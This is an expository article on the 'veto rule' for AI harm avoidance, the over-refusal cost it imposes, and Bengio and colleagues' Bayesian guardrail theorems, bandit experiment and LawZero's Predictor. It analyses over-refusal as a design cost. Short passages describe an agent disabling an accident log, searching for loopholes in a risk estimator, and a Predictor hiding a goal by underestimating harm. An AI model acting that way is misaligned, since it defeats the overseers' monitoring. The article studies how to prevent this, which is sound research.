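# The conservatism cost of letting any plausible harm hypothesis veto an action

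## The veto rule and the cost it imposes

The veto rule is a decision rule for an artificial agent that is uncertain which actions are harmful. The agent keeps several candidate accounts of harm, each consistent with what its designers have taught it, and refuses any action that is harmful under at least one of them. Researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems act as people intend, have discussed such rules for about a decade, mostly under the heading of "conservatism". The rule protects against acting on a wrong account of harm, as long as a correct one is also among the candidates. But adding an account never permits new actions and may rule some out, so an agent that takes many possible harms seriously may be left with little or nothing it can do.

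### Why examples leave the question open

Nobody has written down a complete definition of harm, so designers teach it largely through examples of harmful and harmless actions. Any finite set of examples fits more than one rule. *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why*, a 2022 survey of the field by Thomas and Eli, describes a simple case of this from the work of Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at the Oxford company Aligned AI. An image classifier learns from photographs in which the lions are always in the desert and the huskies always in the snow. It can classify every photograph correctly by recognising either the animal or the background.

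If the classifier controlled a gate, letting a lion through would be harmful and letting a husky through would not. Everything the system has seen would fit two accounts of harm, "do not open for lions" and "do not open when there is sand". These accounts give opposite answers for a lion in the snow or a husky in the desert, but no number of additional photographs like those in the training set would show which is correct.

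A system that keeps only one explanation may well keep the wrong one. Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023) note in *Concept Extrapolation* that classifiers tend to settle on the simplest difference in the data, so one trained on wolves in snow and foxes on grass may learn to tell white backgrounds from green ones. They also describe a medical classifier that seemed to detect collapsed lungs but was actually detecting the chest drains used to treat them.

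Franklin and colleagues give an example that directly concerns harm, the definition of death. For a long time people could define death as the heart stopping, because a stopped heart, permanent unresponsiveness and the decay of the brain always occurred together. Then surgeons learned to stop a heart and restart it, or to replace it. A police AI that still used the old definition would arrest heart transplant surgeons. Franklin and colleagues call it "model splintering" when features that used to be correlated no longer are. An agent that kept both the old definition and a newer one, and refused any action that counted as killing under either, would be safer than one that had picked a definition at random, but it would never assist at a heart transplant.

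### Terms

Let *A* be the set of actions open to the agent in some situation, except doing nothing. A *harm hypothesis* is a candidate account of which actions are harmful, consistent with everything the agent has learned so far. For a hypothesis *H*, let *C(H)* be the set of actions in *A* that are harmful according to *H*. The *plausible set* contains the harm hypotheses that are credible enough to be counted, H1 to H*n*. The designer has to choose how credible a hypothesis must be to count, and this choice matters a good deal.

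The *veto rule* tells the agent to refuse an action if any hypothesis in the plausible set calls it harmful. What is left is the *permitted set*, the actions that every hypothesis in the plausible set calls safe:

permitted set = (*A* minus *C(H1)*) ∩ (*A* minus *C(H2)*) ∩ … ∩ (*A* minus *C(Hn)*)

Each bracket lists the actions that are safe under one hypothesis, and an action is permitted only if it appears on every list. A new hypothesis adds another list to the intersection, so the permitted set either stays the same or shrinks.

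When the agent refuses every other action, it falls back on the *null action*, such as stopping or staying silent. The veto does not apply to the null action, since the agent must do something. This exemption is a convention, and the null action can still be harmful. For example, a sensible hypothesis could predict harm from a surgical robot stopping halfway through an operation.

*Over-refusal* is the refusal of a harmless action. If the harm in opening the gate depends on the animal, then keeping the gate shut to a husky in the desert is an over-refusal. The *conservatism cost* is the value an agent loses through over-refusal, compared with an agent that knows the true account of harm. The number of over-refusals measures this cost only roughly, because refusing one irreplaceable action may lose far more value than refusing nine pointless ones.

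### Disagreement, averages and worst cases

Some descriptions of the rule refer to disagreement instead of objection. The research agenda *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) discusses the KWIK ("knows what it knows") learning framework. A KWIK learner keeps a set of plausible hypotheses and classifies a case only when all of them agree. When they disagree significantly, it outputs the symbol ⊥, and a human can supply the answer.

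Refusing wherever hypotheses disagree leaves an agent with the same permitted actions as the veto. The disagreement rule excludes actions that some hypotheses call safe and others call harmful. The agent also refuses actions that every hypothesis calls harmful, since it is confident about those, and only the actions that every hypothesis calls safe remain. The veto, which refuses an action if any hypothesis objects, excludes both groups in a single step.

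The disagreement version usefully separates refusals that a human answer might reverse from those on which all hypotheses agree. It also gives a natural measure of caution called *coverage*, the share of cases in which a cautious rule gives a verdict instead of abstaining. Under KWIK, unanimous yes and unanimous no verdicts both count towards coverage. The disagreement version matches the veto exactly only if hypotheses give yes-or-no verdicts. If they give probabilities, someone has to set a threshold for significant disagreement, and a generous one allows some actions that the veto would block.

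Two other ways of handling uncertainty are easy to confuse with the veto. An agent that averages over its hypotheses weights each by its probability, so it may take an action that an unlikely hypothesis predicts will cause harm if likelier hypotheses favor it. Under the veto, a hypothesis in the plausible set that predicts harm blocks the action, whatever its probability. An agent that chooses the action with the best worst case compares actions by their worst outcome under any hypothesis and always selects one, even when the veto would block everything except the null action.

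### Origins

The idea came from a worry about goals more than about prohibitions. In Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary*, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute asks how an AI system could learn a concept that is simple and also covers as few things as possible. Suppose that 3, 5, 13 and 19 are instances of a concept and that 4, 14 and 28 are not. "All odd numbers" fits these examples, but so do "odd numbers between 3 and 19", which has nine members, and "primes between 3 and 19", which has seven. The narrowest category that fits contains only the four numbers given as instances.

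If "instance" means "safe" and all four categories are in the plausible set, the veto permits only what the narrowest category permits, which is 3, 5, 13 and 19 and no new numbers. Yudkowsky avoids this by asking for simplicity as well as narrowness, which rules out a bare list of the training examples. His burrito problem requires the same balance. After seeing five burritos and five other objects, the system should be able to make a sixth burrito that differs from the first five in its molecules, but should not make one that contains botulinum toxin, even if it has never been shown a poisoned burrito. Conservatism is practical here because designers cannot list every poison but can fairly easily supply examples that contain none.

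Commenters on the Arbital page proposed treating the problem as an ordinary tradeoff between false positives and false negatives, with wrongly accepting an instance penalized a hundred times as heavily as wrongly rejecting one. Yudkowsky objected that every classifier tries to avoid false positives. The trouble here, he said, is that the training data may be ambiguous in ways nobody has noticed, and so lack the information needed to get the answer right. The veto is more severe than the proposed penalty because it gives no weight to over-refusal.

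Taylor and colleagues divided the subject into two research problems. The first, "inductive ambiguity identification", asks how a system can notice that its training data do not settle a case. They illustrate it with an old and probably untrue story about an army neural network that seemed to tell Soviet tanks from American ones, until the researchers found that all the Soviet tanks had been photographed on sunny days and all the American ones on cloudy days. A system that kept both "tank type" and "brightness" as hypotheses would stop and ask about a bright picture of an American tank. The second problem, "conservative concepts", comes from Yudkowsky. A system that has seen 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects should make a fairly average screwdriver rather than a microscopic one. If its concept were too narrow, it might make none, because it would accept only the 10,000 screwdrivers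 it had seen and could not copy those exactly. Taylor and colleagues connect the two problems by suggesting that a conservative concept could be the set of instances that are unambiguously positive. If "positive" is replaced with "safe", this is the permitted set. They add that nobody yet knows what would make such a concept reasonable.

Armstrong's concept extrapolation programme begins one step earlier, with where the hypotheses come from. Thomas and Eli summarise it as first keeping every extrapolation consistent with the training data, then choosing safely among them. Options for the second stage include conservatism, deferring to humans, and an automatic procedure for discarding certain goals.

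Some small experiments have tested the first stage. In *Concept extrapolation for hypothesis generation*, Leask, Armstrong and Gorman recreated the tank story with real photographs of tanks on bright days and empty forests on dark ones. An ordinary classifier separated the training images perfectly by brightness and then failed on images without that bias. Aligned AI's own algorithm found a second hypothesis that fitted the labels, and a person could tell which hypothesis was about tanks from the two images on which they disagreed most. The company's *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization* tests the same task with labelled photographs of smiling people with the word "HAPPY" written across them and unsmiling people with "SAD". An algorithm has to produce both a classifier of faces and a classifier of text. The company's method scored 0.925 when one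 unlabelled image in ten mixed the two features, on a scale where mostly random behaviour can reach 0.75. Both experiments are toy problems with two hypotheses each, which people had built into the data in advance.

Armstrong has been tentative about the second stage. In *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, a 2022 podcast conversation with Filan, he said that one can always become conservative across the different extrapolations, for example by adding up the logarithms of the values they assign. This is milder than a veto because a gain on one extrapolation can make up for a moderate loss on another. A disastrous score on one still sinks the total, since the logarithm falls without limit as the assigned value approaches zero. Armstrong called the method a placeholder and granted that it does not really work for values that are strictly opposed.

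In *Research projects* he planned to teach an agent about unwanted side effects by letting it observe what normally happens in simulated worlds, where people usually eat the sushi they order and seldom leave vases on conveyor belts. He predicted that the agent would at first be "far too conservative", and the next step was to make it less conservative while keeping as much of the good behaviour as possible.

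### Ten actions and four hypotheses

For example, an agent can choose among ten actions, and its plausible set contains four harm hypotheses. H2 is the true one, but the agent does not know this.

| Action | H1 | H2 (true) | H3 | H4 | Veto rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | harmful | harmful | harmful | harmful | refuse |
| 2 | safe | harmful | harmful | safe | refuse |
| 3 | safe | harmful | safe | safe | refuse |
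| 4, 5, 6 | safe | safe | harmful | safe | refuse |
| 7 | safe | safe | safe | harmful | refuse |
| 8, 9, 10 | safe | safe | safe | safe | permit |

The permitted set is 8, 9 and 10. The agent does no harm, because it refuses actions 1, 2 and 3, the only ones that are harmful under H2. But it also refuses 4, 5, 6 and 7, which are four of the seven harmless actions. Coverage is 40 per cent because the hypotheses agree on four of the ten actions (1, 8, 9 and 10).

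If the agent had trusted a single hypothesis instead, its safety would have depended on which one it happened to pick. With H1 or H4 alone, it would have permitted actions 2 and 3, which are both harmful. With H3 alone, it would have permitted action 3 and still refused three harmless actions.

The conservatism cost of the four over-refusals depends on the values of the actions. Suppose the agent may perform only one action. If the best harmless action is action 5, with a value of 10, and the best permitted action has a value of 6, the conservatism cost is 4. If the best harmless action is action 9, which is permitted, the cost is zero.

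H3 accounts for three over-refusals and H4 for one. H1 adds none, because the other hypotheses already veto action 1. *Pruning* a hypothesis means removing it from the plausible set, either because evidence refutes it or because its veto blocks too many actions. Pruning H3 would restore actions 4, 5 and 6, none of which is harmful, while pruning H2 would restore only action 3, which is harmful. To the agent, the two cases differ only in that keeping H3 blocks more actions. If H3 had been the true hypothesis, pruning it would have allowed three harmful actions.

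Counting objections does not help either. A *partial veto* is a rule under which a single objection does not always block an action. If the agent required two objections, it would allow all four harmless actions it now refuses, since only one hypothesis objects to each. But it would also allow action 3, which is harmful, because only the true hypothesis objects to it.

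## What safety the veto buys

The case for the veto rule rests on three premises: the true harm hypothesis is in the plausible set, it stays there as evidence arrives, and the agent correctly works out what each hypothesis implies about each action. If they hold, the true hypothesis vetoes every harmful action, so no permitted action is harmful.

The agent does not have to know which hypothesis is true, and the others can be absurd, since they can only add vetoes. The agent's calculations don't all have to be correct either, because harm gets through only if the agent wrongly concludes that a harmful action is safe under the true hypothesis. The opposite mistake makes the agent refuse a safe action, which loses value but hurts nobody, leaving aside harm done by inaction.

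The premises are sufficient for safety but not necessary. In the example with ten actions, leaving out the true hypothesis, H2, lets through only one of the three harmful actions, because H3 happens to veto the other two. The agent is safe as long as each harmful action is vetoed by at least one hypothesis in the set. But a designer cannot check this without already knowing which actions are harmful, so the formal results assume that the true hypothesis is in the set.

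### A committee with one correct member

In practice, evidence seldom refutes a hypothesis outright, and many hypotheses give a probability of harm instead of a yes-or-no answer. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, worked out how much of the argument still holds under these conditions. Their "theories" serve as harm hypotheses. Each one models how the world produces the agent's observations and gives the probability that an action will cause harm. A *guardrail*, a program that checks the agent's proposed actions, rejects any action whose estimated probability of harm is above a chosen threshold.

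They illustrate the idea with a committee of wise people. Each member has a theory that fits the data equally well, and one of the theories is correct, but nobody knows which. Averaging the members' estimates of harm amounts to taking a vote, which can approve a harmful action if the correct member is in the minority. Taking the highest estimate avoids this problem because it is always at least as high as the correct member's.

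Hypotheses are rarely equally credible, so Bengio and colleagues weight them by posterior probability. Each hypothesis starts with a prior probability, set before any data arrive. The agent multiplies this by the probability that the hypothesis gave to the data that then appeared, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. For example, an agent might hold five hypotheses about one proposed action:

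| Hypothesis | Posterior probability | Probability of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.006 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.006 |
| D | 0.04 | 0.60 | 0.024 |
| E | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.009 |

The average estimate, which is the sum of the last column, is 5 per cent. The highest is 90 per cent, from a hypothesis that is very probably false.

Proposition 3.3 uses a compromise, the hypothesis with the largest product. Here that is D, so the guardrail would put the risk at 60 per cent. Write τ for a hypothesis, τ* for the true one and *x* for an action in its context, and let τ′ be the hypothesis that maximises P(τ | data) × P(harm | *x*, τ, data). The proposition states that after enough observations

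P(harm | *x*, τ*, data) ≤ P(harm | *x*, τ′, data)

In their proof, Bengio and colleagues assume a finite or countable list of distinct hypotheses, a prior above zero for the true one, and observations drawn independently from one unchanging source. The posterior probability of the true hypothesis then approaches 1 and eventually stays above that of every rival. From then on, a rival can have a larger product of posterior probability and harm probability only if it assigns a higher probability to harm, so the cautious estimate is never below the true probability of harm.

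The proposition does not establish when that point comes. Suppose the true hypothesis has a posterior of 0.1 and implies a 50 per cent risk from an action, while a rival has a posterior of 0.8 and implies a 10 per cent risk. Multiplying posterior by risk gives 0.05 for the true hypothesis and 0.08 for the rival, so the guardrail uses the rival's estimate and reports 10 per cent instead of the true 50 per cent. An agent's observations are not independent draws anyway, since they depend on its past actions.

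### Keeping the truth in the set

Without independent data, the true hypothesis may never become the most probable one, but its posterior is unlikely to fall very far. For any δ between 0 and 1, there is a probability of at least 1 − δ that this posterior never drops below δ times the prior. Bengio and colleagues explain this by treating 1 divided by the posterior of the true hypothesis as the price of a share. They show that this price does not rise on average, so nobody can expect to profit by holding the share. If the price had more than a one in twenty chance of ever rising twentyfold, an investor could expect a profit by buying the share and selling it after such a rise, so the chance must be one in twenty or less.

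They also show that this limit is close to the best possible, using an example with two hypotheses. The true hypothesis assigns a probability of δ to a particular first observation, the false one assigns it a probability of 1, and the two agree about everything afterwards. With a δ of 0.05 and a prior of 0.01 for the truth, there is a 5 per cent chance that this observation occurs and cuts the posterior of the truth to about 0.0005, and no later observation can raise it.

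The plausible set therefore has to be wide enough to keep a hypothesis that has had bad luck. Its width depends on a parameter, alpha (α), between 0 and 1. The agent ranks the hypotheses from most to least probable and keeps a running total of their probabilities. The hypothesis in place *n* belongs to the plausible set if its own probability is at least α times the running total up to and including it:

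P(τ*n* | data) ≥ α × [P(τ1 | data) + … + P(τ*n* | data)]

For the five hypotheses in the table, the shares of the running total are 100, 37.5, 15.8, 4 and 1 per cent. An α of 0.1 admits A, B and C, and the highest harm estimate among them is 4 per cent. Lowering α to 0.03 also admits D, which raises the highest estimate to 60 per cent. An α of 0.01 or below admits all five. At an α of 0.1, the veto is less cautious than the average, which came to 5 per cent, because the average gives a little weight to D and E, which the veto excludes.

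Proposition 4.4 states how small α must be. If

α < δ × P(τ*)

where P(τ*) is the prior probability of the true hypothesis, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true hypothesis is in the plausible set at every moment. This follows from the limit on bad luck. The posterior of the truth stays at or above δ × P(τ*), which is more than α, and the running total can never exceed 1, so the truth always passes the test.

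Proposition 4.5 draws the conclusion about harm. Under the same condition, and with the same probability,

P(harm | *x*, τ*, data) ≤ the highest P(harm | *x*, τ, data) for any τ in the plausible set

The bound follows from the committee argument, because the agent takes the highest value over a set of hypotheses that includes the true one. A guardrail built on this bound is a veto rule: it rejects an action if the risk under any hypothesis in the set exceeds the rejection threshold.

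The guarantee covers all times and actions together, so δ is the chance that it ever fails. But it is weaker than the conclusion of the original argument. A permitted action may still cause harm with any probability up to the rejection threshold, and these risks add up. Bengio and colleagues calculate that an agent taking 25 actions, each with a 10 per cent chance of harm, has about a 93 per cent chance of causing harm at least once.

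### How small alpha has to be

Suppose there are 1,024 hypotheses, all equally likely at the start, and the designer accepts a δ of 0.05. Then α must be below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005, so a hypothesis with roughly one chance in 20,000 of being true can veto an action. Doubling the number of hypotheses halves the prior of each, and so halves the limit on α.

When the priors are equal, the condition means that no hypothesis leaves the plausible set until the data have cut its probability to less than δ (here a twentieth) times its starting value. This protects false hypotheses too, because the agent cannot tell in advance which hypothesis is true. When the priors are unequal, the designer has to guess how low the true hypothesis's prior might be, and loses the guarantee if the guess is too high.

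By the same arithmetic, α must be below 0.01 in the small table if the five hypotheses were equally likely at the start and δ is 0.05. The plausible set then includes E, and the estimated risk of the action is 90 per cent. The bound in Proposition 4.3 avoids the plausible set by dividing the largest product by δ × P(τ*). Here that is 0.024 divided by 0.01, or 2.4, which is useless as an upper limit on a probability.

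The condition on α sets no lower limit, and a smaller α satisfies it by a wider margin. The theorem does not account for the harmless actions blocked by the additional hypotheses that a smaller α admits.

### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues measured this loss in a simulated bandit, a standard test problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses one of several options, called arms, and receives a random reward. Their bandit has ten arms, each with some of ten possible features, and a hidden list determines which features earn reward. An arm's expected reward is the number of its features that earn reward, and the actual reward varies around this with a standard deviation of 1. The arms' features and the hidden list change at random between episodes.

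The agent can see the features but not the list. It starts by treating all 1,024 possible lists as equally likely and updates their probabilities after each reward. It picks arms at random, favoring those with higher expected rewards. If a reward exceeds a certain limit, the bandit explodes and the episode ends, which the paper counts as a death. The limit is the expected reward of the best arm, averaged over many random episodes, so the arms with the highest rewards are also the most likely to cause an explosion. Bengio and colleagues designed it this way to imitate situations in which profit conflicts with safety. An episode lasts at most 25 steps, and it ends early if the guardrail rejects every arm.

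They ran 10,000 episodes with each of four guardrails, at several rejection thresholds:

| Guardrail | Estimate it compares with the threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating | risk under the true list, which a real guardrail could not know | almost no deaths at low thresholds, many at 0.1 |
| Posterior predictive | average risk over all lists | no deaths at low thresholds, frequent deaths at higher ones, generally less reward than cheating |
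| Proposition 3.3 | risk under the list with the largest product | about as conservative as Proposition 4.5 with a low α |
| Proposition 4.5 | highest risk in the plausible set | depends strongly on α |

With α close to 1, the guardrail based on Proposition 4.5 rarely rejected an arm, and the agent often died. Up to a point the agent collected more reward this way, but at a threshold of 0.1 so many episodes ended early that reward began to fall. With α close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost everything. Deaths and reward were both low, and raising the threshold changed little because the guardrail's estimates were far above the true risks. With α in the middle of its range, the guardrail performed much like the posterior predictive one, sometimes with more deaths and less reward and sometimes the reverse.

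The design of the bandit explains the paralysis at low α. The explosion limit is about 4.1. Before the first pull, every list is in the plausible set, including the one on which all ten features are rewarding. On that list, an arm with five features, the average number, has an expected reward of 5 and about an 80 per cent chance of exploding. If only two of its features are rewarding, the true chance is about 2 per cent. At a rejection threshold of 0.1, an arm can pass only if it has two features or fewer. About one arm in eighteen does, and in more than half of all episodes none of the ten arms qualifies. The agent then stops before its first pull, so it earns no reward and learns nothing.

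A second test examined how tight the bound is. An agent pulled arms at random for 10,000 episodes with no guardrail and no explosions, while Bengio and colleagues compared the highest estimate in the plausible set with the true risk. According to Proposition 4.5, the estimate should equal or exceed the true risk with a frequency of at least 1 − α/P(τ*), which reaches zero once α is 1/1,024. For larger values of α, the estimate was high enough far more often than this because it overestimated the risk of the less dangerous arms. For arms with a true risk of 50 per cent, a large α usually gave an estimate that was too low, so a guardrail can be overcautious most of the time and still fail to block dangerous actions.

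The experiment does not test the premises of the safety argument, because its design makes them true. The hidden list is always among the 1,024, and that number is small enough for exact calculation. The experiment does show where the guarantee applies. An α in the middle of the range is hundreds of times larger than 1/1,024, so the guarantee did not cover the settings that performed about as well as averaging, and the settings it did cover allowed the agent almost no actions.

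The first of the six open problems at the end of the paper is to bound how much overcautiousness hampers the agent. Some simple hypotheses may fit the data however much of it arrives and still wrongly predict that harmless actions will cause harm. Bengio and colleagues suggest that a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour might help.

### If the truth is missing

These bounds all hold only if the true hypothesis has a prior above zero. Bengio and colleagues give an example of what can go wrong otherwise. An agent watches flips of a fair coin but has only two hypotheses, one that the coin favours heads and one that it favours tails by the same amount. The agent swings infinitely often between near-certainty in one and near-certainty in the other, and gets arbitrarily close to certainty in both. Each time it is nearly certain, the plausible set shrinks to a single hypothesis, which is false.

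The result is milder when the data are independent. If the true hypothesis is missing, the posterior concentrates on the available hypotheses that best predict the data. This may offer little safety where harm is rare, because a hypothesis can predict ordinary events very well and still be wrong about the few cases in which somebody gets hurt.

*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a critical note on a web forum, challenges this assumption. The note accepts the proofs and calls the theorem non-trivial, but objects that no weaker guarantee remains when the truth is missing from the agent's hypotheses, and that nobody can check the assumption independently. Checking it would require verifying that the hypotheses include a model of the world that is adequate in every respect relevant to harm. The note argues that, for a system that acts in many domains, this is the original safety problem again.

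The objection is right about the theorem but too strong when applied to the rule. A veto can still block harmful actions when the true hypothesis is missing, as H3 did in the example with ten actions, although nobody can say in advance how often. Designers can make this more likely, without knowing the truth, by adding more cautious hypotheses. The extreme case is the bare list of known safe examples that Yudkowsky wanted to exclude, which makes the agent safe if the examples are correct but rules out anything new. The difficulty is keeping the agent safe without blocking too many harmless actions.

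In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) defend a similar assumption by making the list of hypotheses enormous. The list contains causal models of any length, written in natural language, mathematics or computer code. They argue that every known scientific model has a place on such a list, because a computer program can carry out any step-by-step calculation (the Church–Turing thesis). A hypothesis's prior probability falls exponentially with the length of its description.

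This makes it more plausible that the list contains the true model, but Proposition 4.4 would then require a much smaller α. If each additional bit of description halves a hypothesis's prior, it also halves the largest α for which the guarantee holds. For a true model 100 bits long and a δ of 0.05, α would have to be below about 4 × 10⁻³², and real scientific models are much longer than 100 bits.

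A correct model of the world also does not determine what counts as harm. In the 2026 paper, the designers specify a harmful event in ordinary language, and the system can allow for several interpretations of it. Bengio and colleagues call the choice of event a very difficult normative question and leave it open. They add that a specification that could withstand optimisation pressure would "arguably already solve the alignment problem", but they do not think their argument needs a perfect specification.

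### If the records are wrong

Evidence can also eliminate a true hypothesis that was in the set from the start. The results above assume that the data come from the process that the true hypothesis describes. Bengio and colleagues consider an agent that learns about harm from a recording system, such as a log of accidents. One hypothesis is that the log shows whether harm has occurred, and another is that it shows whether anyone has recorded harm. As long as the log works properly, both hypotheses fit every entry equally well, so their relative probability doesn't change. If the log fails, the entries fit the second hypothesis better, and the first, which captures what people care about, becomes less probable.

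The veto helps here because an agent that followed only the most probable hypothesis might settle on the second and treat disabling the log as harmless. With a small enough α, both hypotheses are very likely to remain in the plausible set until the first failure. If the first hypothesis counts tampering as harmful, the veto blocks the first act of tampering, so the agent never makes the evidence misleading itself. The veto cannot prevent the log from failing by accident. Designers can also remove the true hypothesis themselves by pruning it when its veto becomes inconvenient.

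### If the calculations are wrong

The bandit had only 1,024 hypotheses, few enough for a computer to check one at a time, but a realistic agent would have far too many. Bengio and colleagues hope to train neural networks to estimate the posterior quickly, but they note that the plausible set is much harder to approximate than the posterior alone. The guardrail also has to find the plausible hypothesis that predicts harm most strongly each time the agent proposes an action. Complete theories of the world may be too large for this, so one open problem is how to derive bounds from partial explanations, like those people give when they warn each other about what could go wrong.

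Errors in the risk estimates would affect both the safety the veto provides and how often it refuses harmless actions. The highest of several thousand noisy estimates is often one that happens to be too high, so noise would tend to cause more over-refusals. But an agent that searches through many possible actions will tend to find those whose estimated risk is too low. Bengio and colleagues worry about this second effect in particular, because neural networks are vulnerable to inputs designed to fool them and an agent might learn to look for loopholes in the risk estimator. They ask how to correct for such errors conservatively but do not offer a method.

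### LawZero's guardrail

Yoshua Bengio launched the nonprofit LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic donors, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. Its main project is Scientist AI, a system that would estimate how likely statements are to be true without having goals of its own. The central component, called the Predictor, would also serve as a guardrail. Before the system releases an answer, the Predictor estimates the chance of a specified harmful event if the answer goes out and the chance if it does not. The system withholds the answer if

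log-odds(harm if released) − log-odds(harm if withheld) ≥ trigger threshold

Log-odds are the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of harm. The 2026 paper also uses α for the trigger threshold, but this α is unrelated to the one that defines the plausible set.

LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, an account for general readers, gives the example of a user who asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55 per cent chance that the steps would work. It then estimates a 30 per cent chance that telling the user this number would cause an event the designers count as harmful, so the system returns "noprediction" instead.

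The Predictor averages over its hypotheses instead of letting any plausible one veto an action, so the rule is closer to the posterior predictive guardrail in the bandit experiment. If D in the table were true, the real risk would be 60 per cent, but the calculation would use the average of 5 per cent. The rule is stricter than that figure suggests because it compares the risk with the risk under silence. If the event had a one in 10,000 chance under silence, a rise to 5 per cent would multiply the odds by more than 500, and a low trigger threshold would catch it.

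The theorem in the 2026 paper addresses a different danger, that training might produce a Predictor that systematically underestimates harm in pursuit of a hidden goal. The probability of this is at most the largest share of dangerous Predictors among randomly initialised ones with about the same training error, multiplied by the factor by which training could increase that share. Bengio and colleagues argue that both quantities should be small, because serious harm would take many coordinated mistakes and training never rewards the Predictor for the consequences of its answers.

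They give the example of a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. To do severe harm to 100 users over 100 critical turns each, the guardrail might have to misjudge all 10,000 turns in the same direction. If 1 per cent of Predictors made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share that made all of them would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The theorem does not assume independence, and the number is only an illustration. They acknowledge that nobody can compute either quantity directly in practice.

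The theorem supports the safety argument's premise about calculation against only one kind of error. It does not cover honest mistakes from too little data or computing power, or establish whether the available data are enough to recognise the relevant hazards. The argument also relies on two assumptions about the guardrail. The first is that withholding an answer is the cautious choice, which may not hold where silence carries its own risks. The second is that the total risk stays within bounds. Designers must assume this or check it separately, because many answers that are acceptable one at a time may add up to a serious risk.

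The press release for the paper, LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), states that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. This claim is about honest prediction. Caution still has a downside, because even a perfectly accurate Predictor would withhold answers that raise the risk past the trigger threshold, and some of those answers would have done no harm. How many depends on where the designers set the threshold.

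The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* describes LawZero's immediate aim as a tool that other companies could attach to their existing models. The July 2026 paper sets out requirements for preparing the training data but gives no finished algorithm, and it leaves much of the empirical testing to future work. In November 2026, Be Giant still described the system as under construction.

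## How the permitted set shrinks as hypotheses are added

In the bandit experiment, the values of α that were low enough for the safety guarantee included so many hypotheses that the agent could do almost nothing. How soon an agent reaches that point depends on how many hypotheses it holds and how much overlap there is among the actions they rule out.

### Adding one hypothesis

The permitted set is an intersection, so adding a hypothesis can shrink it but never enlarge it. An action that one hypothesis rules out stays forbidden even if a new hypothesis classes it as safe. The same is true when hypotheses give probabilities. The guardrail that Bengio and colleagues built on Proposition 4.5 uses the highest estimate of harm in the plausible set, and adding a hypothesis cannot lower that estimate.

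Lengthening the list from which the agent draws its plausible set can instead make the agent less cautious, because the probabilities on that list must add up to 1. Take the example with hypotheses A to E and an α of 0.03, where D was just probable enough to count and put the risk at 60 per cent. Suppose the designer adds a hypothesis F, with a posterior of 0.5 and a risk estimate of 1 per cent. The other posteriors halve, and D's share of the running total falls from 4 to 2 per cent. That is below α, so D can no longer veto the action, and the highest estimate in the plausible set is now 4 per cent. If D had stayed in the set, adding F would have changed nothing.

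### The rate of shrinkage

Suppose each hypothesis wrongly vetoes 2 per cent of harmless actions. With *n* hypotheses, the share of harmless actions still permitted is 0.98 if the hypotheses all veto the same actions, 0.98ⁿ if their vetoes are independent, and 1 − 0.02*n* if no two veto the same action, until it reaches zero at *n* = 50.

| Hypotheses | Same 2 per cent | Independent | No overlap |
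|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| 10 | 98% | 82% | 80% |
| 50 | 98% | 36% | 0% |
| 100 | 98% | 13% | 0% |
| 500 | 98% | 0.004% | 0% |

The outer columns show the limits on the size of the permitted set for any pattern of overlap. With ten hypotheses, independent vetoes shrink the set almost as much as vetoes that never overlap, because two hypotheses rarely rule out the same action by chance. When vetoes are independent, the permitted set halves with about every 34 additional hypotheses.

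Independence is a strong assumption, and it can fail in two simple ways. First, some hypotheses may be near-copies of others. If 100 hypotheses consist of ten groups of ten near-copies, they shrink the permitted set only as much as ten independent hypotheses would, and 82 per cent of harmless actions remain permitted. Second, hypotheses may veto some harmless actions more often than others. Suppose half of all harmless actions are routine and never vetoed, while each hypothesis vetoes 4 per cent of the other half. Each hypothesis still vetoes 2 per cent of harmless actions overall, but after 100 hypotheses about 51 per cent remain permitted instead of 13 per cent, and nearly all of these are routine.

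### Hypotheses that cost nothing

Governments face a similar problem. In *Decision Making in Political Systems*, Tsebelis (1995) defines veto players as people or bodies who must agree before the status quo can change. He argues that change becomes less likely when there are more veto players and their positions are further apart.

Adding a player with a veto does not always block more changes, however. In *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (2000), Tsebelis represents each player's ideal policy as a point in a space of possible policies and assumes that players prefer policies closer to their own point. Suppose party 2's point lies on a straight line between those of parties 1 and 3. Party 2 will then favor any change that parties 1 and 3 both prefer to the status quo, so giving it a veto blocks nothing more. Tsebelis describes party 2 as "absorbed".

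This absorption rule holds for any number of players and policy dimensions, as long as the newcomer's ideal point lies in the region spanned by the other players' ideal points. If the existing players all prefer some policy X to the status quo, their ideal points all lie on X's side of the boundary halfway between the two. The whole region they span is therefore on X's side, so the newcomer also prefers X.

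A French president from the same camp as the parliamentary majority is absorbed in this way. But when President Mitterrand faced a right-wing majority, he refused to sign the government's ordinances, so the government had to submit the same measures to parliament as ordinary bills. Adding a veto player outside the region can even make all change impossible. In Tsebelis's simplified diagram of American government, the House and the Senate could agree on many new policies if each were a single player, but once the president is added, no new policy is acceptable to all three.

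For an AI agent, the null action takes the place of the status quo. Harm hypotheses don't need ideal points, so the rule is simpler. A new hypothesis adds no refusals if the existing ones together already condemn every action it condemns. In the example with ten actions, a fifth hypothesis that condemns only actions 2 and 3 adds no refusals, since H2 condemns both. One that condemns only actions 3 and 7 also adds none, because H2 condemns 3 and H4 condemns 7. But one that condemns only action 8 removes a third of the permitted set.

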